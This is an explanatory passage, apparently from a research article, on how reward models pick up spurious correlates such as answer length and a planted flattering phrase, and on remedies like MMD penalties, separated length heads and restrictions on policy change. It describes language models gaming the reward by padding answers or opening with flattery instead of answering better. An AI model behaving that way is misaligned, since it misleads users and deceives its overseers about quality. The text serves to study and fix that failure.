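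They therefore use a statistical substitute. They sort answers into groups by length and penalize the reward model if the distribution of its scores differs between groups. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}).$$

The first part is the ordinary loss for learning from preferences, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In the second part, $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in group $m$, MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance counts.

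Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe a related approach from an earlier system called ODIN, whose reward model represents length and quality separately. One output accounts for the effect of length, and the other is meant to capture the quality of the content. Only the second serves as the reward when the language model trains.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues call independence from length a necessary but not sufficient condition for invariance, so equal scores across length groups don't guarantee it. Even the necessity depends on their causal diagram and can fail if length and quality share a cause. In the earlier model of long answers, quality was $Q = C + e_1$ and length was $L = C + e_2$, where $C$ is the writer's knowledge. Padding wouldn't change a perfect reward, $r = Q$, but the penalty would still apply because that reward has a correlation of 0.5 with length.

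The reward $Q - L/2$ would avoid the penalty because it is independent of length in the original answers, but it drops by a full point when a language model adds two units of harmless padding. The reward $e_1$ would also avoid the penalty and is unaffected by padding, but its correlation with quality is only 0.71, compared with 0.87 for $Q - L/2$. Training would therefore tend to favour $Q - L/2$, which penalises added length. This could be one way to produce the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues suspected in recent reward models, although the developers of those models used a different method.

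Wang, Zhao and colleagues also test applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. Preferred answers can then be longer on average, but the same difficulty can arise within each group.

### Better scores and better behaviour

To study flattery, Wang, Zhao and colleagues planted a correlate in the training data. The user in each prompt suggests the correct answer but expresses doubt. In 80% of the training pairs, the preferred reply begins with "Yes, you are right", and in the other 20% the rejected reply does. Because they created the pattern, they know what the reward model should ignore. They report that their method reduced the effects of this bias and three others: length, shortcuts based on associated concepts, and discrimination between demographic groups.

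The planted phrase also shows why a reward model's accuracy on preference data is a poor guide to what a language model trained on it will learn. A reward model that checked only for the phrase would pick the preferred reply 80% of the time, but a language model could maximize this reward by beginning every reply with the phrase, without getting any more answers right. A reward model that ignored the phrase and identified the better reply 75% of the time would score lower on the same test but be much better to train on.

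Evidence about the cause of a failure has to come from the trained model's behaviour. Leng and colleagues, for example, changed how a reward model responded to stated confidence, then measured the calibration of the language model trained with it.

Removing a correlate from the reward can also fail when the diagnosis is correct, because other correlates remain. Suppose a reward adds up quality, length and confidence of tone, and a unit of training effort can raise quality by 0.5, length by 2 or confidence by 1. Training will increase length. If the designer removes length from the reward, training will increase confidence instead, and quality will be no higher than before, even though length was a cause of the original failure. Restrictions and repairs have an advantage here because neither requires the designer to identify the correlate in advance.

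A researcher could learn more by combining the remedies. She could train language models with the original reward and with one that ignores length, using both a loose and a tight restriction on how much the model can change. If length has no effect on quality, ignoring it should improve quality under both restrictions, because the model no longer uses part of its permitted change on padding. If length is useful up to a point, ignoring it should help under the loose restriction but do some harm under the tight one, where added length was still improving the answers. She would need to check that the new reward ignores length rather than penalizing it, since a penalty could cause the same harm.
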